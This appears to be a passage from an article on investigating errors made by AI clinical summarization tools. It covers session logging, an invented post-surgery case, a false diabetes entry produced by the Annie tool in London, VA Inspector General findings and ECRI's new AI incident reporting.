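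An error can have several sources, and the reviewer's part should be examined separately. A reviewer who approved a faulty summary let the error through, but that finding is useful only if the reviewer had the means to catch it. Blaming a night doctor for not knowing something nobody had recorded, for example, would not fix the source of the error.

Saving the exact input is the most demanding requirement, and ChatEHR's session logs, as Shah and colleagues describe them, don't include it. The logs list the data sources and the time range, so an investigator would have to reconstruct the input from these. Saving it would take little storage. An average session of 800,000 tokens is about 3 megabytes of text, so the first 23,000 sessions would have filled roughly 75 gigabytes, less than many phones can hold. Privacy is a bigger concern, because every saved input is another copy of a patient's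 record. The hospital should protect these copies as it protects the record and delete them after a fixed period.

### A patient after bowel surgery

In an invented case, a woman of 67 is recovering from the removal of part of her bowel. On the fourth morning, an agent runs at 6:00 a.m. and writes: "Recovering well. Inflammation falling. On course to go home tomorrow." A junior doctor approves the summary at 7:05. At 1:00 p.m. a surgeon finds that her abdomen is rigid. The join in her bowel has leaked, and she needs an emergency operation.

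The investigators list six things that could have raised the alarm and trace each one:

| Warning sign | What they find | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid abdomen | Nobody had pressed on it since the previous evening | Patient not observed |
| Heart rate of 116 | A nurse measured it at 2:10 and entered it at 6:40 | Record late |
| "Muddled, not herself" | A nurse typed this at 3:20 in a comment field that the agent does not load | Retrieval |
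| More pain than the day before | The surgeon's evening note reached the model, but the prompt says to leave out minor symptoms | Instruction |
| Rising inflammation | The input gave a marker in her blood as 120 on day two and 185 on day three; the summary reversed them | Model |
| A chart that no longer matched the summary | The heart rate was visible by 7:05, but the doctor approved the text after 35 seconds without opening the chart | Reviewer |

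A more capable model would certainly have fixed the error in one row. It might also have judged that new pain after bowel surgery is not a minor symptom, but the hospital would be unwise to depend on that. Loading the comment field is a small software change. Running the agent at 7:00 instead of 6:00 would have captured the heart rate, but the summary would have been ready later. The reviewer's screen could also show any abnormal measurement that has arrived since the agent ran.

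The first row is different because no log can show when the abdomen became rigid. If the leak began at noon, an examination at 7:00 would have found nothing. The agent could still have written "no abdominal examination recorded since 8:30 last night", and a doctor who read that might have examined the patient.

Investigators who already know about the leak will find the warning signs obvious, so they should count how often the same signs appear in patients who recover normally. Suppose 30 of the ward's last 200 patients had a heart rate above 110 at some point, and only two of the 30 had a leak. An urgent alert for that sign alone would be a false alarm for the other 28, so it would be better to include the sign in the morning summary.

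### The false diabetes entry in London

One case shows how far an investigation can get without these logs. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-20s who received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes, though he had never had the disease. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and looked through his record with him.

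They found a summary labeled as produced by Annie, an AI tool that the company Anima Health sells to family doctors for handling incoming documents. It dated from around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis but did not mention this. It described chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, listed drugs and doses, and gave the sender's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City.

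The last step is the best documented. A National Health Service representative said that a staff member had noticed the mistake and begun to correct it, but then got distracted and saved the original version. The software still allowed the uncorrected text into the record. Annie's registration as a low-risk device depended on human review before anything entered the record. A safer design would discard the original draft once someone starts to edit it, or ask for a second confirmation before adding a serious new diagnosis.

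The reason Annie produced the text is unknown, and Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions. The address looks like a placeholder from a sample document. Someone may have attached such a document to the man's file, in which case the model could have summarized it accurately. The model may instead have copied an example from its prompt, or received a blank or unreadable page and invented the text. Each of these causes would need a different fix, and someone with the exact input and prompt version could probably identify the right one in minutes.

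The invitation presumably came from a system that relied on the false diagnosis. If ChatEHR summarized this man's record, it could repeat "type 2 diabetes", and the fact-checker would mark the claim as supported because it matches the entry. Once someone files an AI mistake in the record, other systems can copy it, and a correction has to reach all of them. This patient noticed the error because he knew he was healthy, but an older person with several illnesses might have believed the letter.

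### Reporting across hospitals

One practice in London can treat an imaginary hospital in the agent's output as a single slip, but if ten practices report the same one, the cause is almost certainly in the product. Finding such patterns requires staff to recognize that AI was involved and to have somewhere to report the error.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national network of hospitals. In January 2026, its Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. Staff could paste patient information into two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and copy the results into the patient's record. The people who introduced the tools for clinical use had not coordinated with the department's patient safety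 center.

The VA Office of Inspector General's full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, followed in June 2026. Inspectors searched the department's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. AI's role in problems probably went unrecorded because staff file reports by what happened to the patient, such as a wrong dose, and the form had no category for AI. If AI had played a part in only one report in 10,000, there would have been about 18 such reports a year. The record also didn't mark which notes a chat tool had helped to write, so nobody could check them later.

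The inspectors also found that the department applied different rules to similar work. It required testing and monitoring for an AI scribe but not for the chat tools, yet 56 of 135 prompts that staff had shared were for writing clinical notes. Department leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text that can enter a patient's record.

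In August, ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, opened its reporting network to errors involving AI. Hospitals and clinicians anywhere in the country can report incidents confidentially and for free, including errors caught in time. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate, tell whoever reported the incident what they found, and issue public warnings when they identify a hazard.

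ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for safety, quality or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9%, about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision. The survey is too small and selective to show how common such errors are. The 35% who were unsure whether they had encountered one may be its most telling result, because a hospital would expect people in these roles to know.

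Reports can reveal a new kind of failure, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported or how often people used each tool. For the same reason, a product with ten reports may be safer than one with two. Reports are more useful when they include the model and prompt versions, the data the agent received, and the point at which the fact was lost. ECRI could then distinguish a broken laboratory feed at one hospital from a fault in a product that hundreds of hospitals use.

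The VA has agreed to train staff to recognize and report AI-related events and plans to add an AI category to its reporting form. Its target date for the training and the wider monitoring is April 2027.
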